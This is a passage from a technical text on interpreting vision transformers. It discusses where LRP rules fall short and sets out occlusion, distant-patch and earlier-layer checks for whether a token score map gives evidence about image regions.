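Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP rules for transformers lose some relevance because they ignore the position encoding. Relevance that belongs to the position vector is also not evidence about what the patch shows.

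A map can look convincing even when the propagation has failed. Nishankar and colleagues found that extending AttnLRP to several newer architectures without suitable rules made the total relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large, but the maps still located objects well. Comparing the total relevance with the class score would catch this error.

### Checks to run on a token map

Someone who wants to use a token map as evidence about image regions can test where that evidence came from, using the same model and images. If the map is only used to outline objects, comparing it with correct outlines is enough.

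| Check | Supports a regional reading | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlude the bright region in the input | The class score falls much more than when similar regions elsewhere are removed | Other regions matter more |
| Change distant patches and measure the bright token's score | The score stays about the same, but changes when the token's own region changes | The distant change matters as much or more |
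| Repeat the map at an earlier layer | The same region is already bright | The bright spot moves, or appears late on plain background |

Occlusion can check a per-token score map by comparing the effect of dropping the bright region's tokens as a group before the first block with the effect of dropping equally large regions elsewhere. Repeating the test with natural replacements, such as patches from other photographs, is useful because dropping tokens and replacing pixels fail in different ways. If removing the bright region has little effect, the next test is to keep only that region. A high remaining score would show that the region is sufficient but that other regions contain the same evidence.

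It helps to compare a token map with one that ignores the image, such as a bright blob in the centre. Nishankar and colleagues found that the brightest point of such a blob almost always fell on the object, because the objects were large and central. A token map should predict the effects of occlusion better than the blob does.

**Changing distant patches.** Occlusion measures the final answer, so it can't show what a particular token depends on. For that, let $q_i(x)$ be the token's score on the map, and compare

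$$|q_i(x) - q_i(x_{\text{own}})| \quad \text{with} \quad |q_i(x) - q_i(x_{\text{far}})|,$$

where $x_{\text{own}}$ has a new patch at the token's own location and $x_{\text{far}}$ has new patches elsewhere. In the two-patch example, removing patch B takes away 30% of token B's value, while removing patch A takes away 70%. This result would rule out reading the bright token as a statement about patch B.

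The strongest evidence that a per-token score describes the image region around its token is that replacing everything outside that region with several different backgrounds hardly changes the score. Changing only one distant patch isn't enough, because the token may draw a little from each of many patches. Measuring the change in the score is better than measuring the change in the whole token, because much of the token can change without affecting the score map.

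Repeating the scoring at an earlier layer is the weakest check, because heads in some models mix information across the whole image from the first blocks. The two maps could agree because both contain the same misplaced evidence, or disagree because the earlier tokens don't yet combine enough context to represent an object such as a dog. A bright spot on a blank wall that appears only in the later map is more informative. If its token also has an unusually high norm, it probably holds global information. Covering the wall while leaving the object visible would test this.

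The size of the region matters in all three checks. If a token's score depends on the 5 by 5 block of patches around it but not on the rest of the image, the map supports a claim about that block, even if it can't show which of the 25 patches affected the score.
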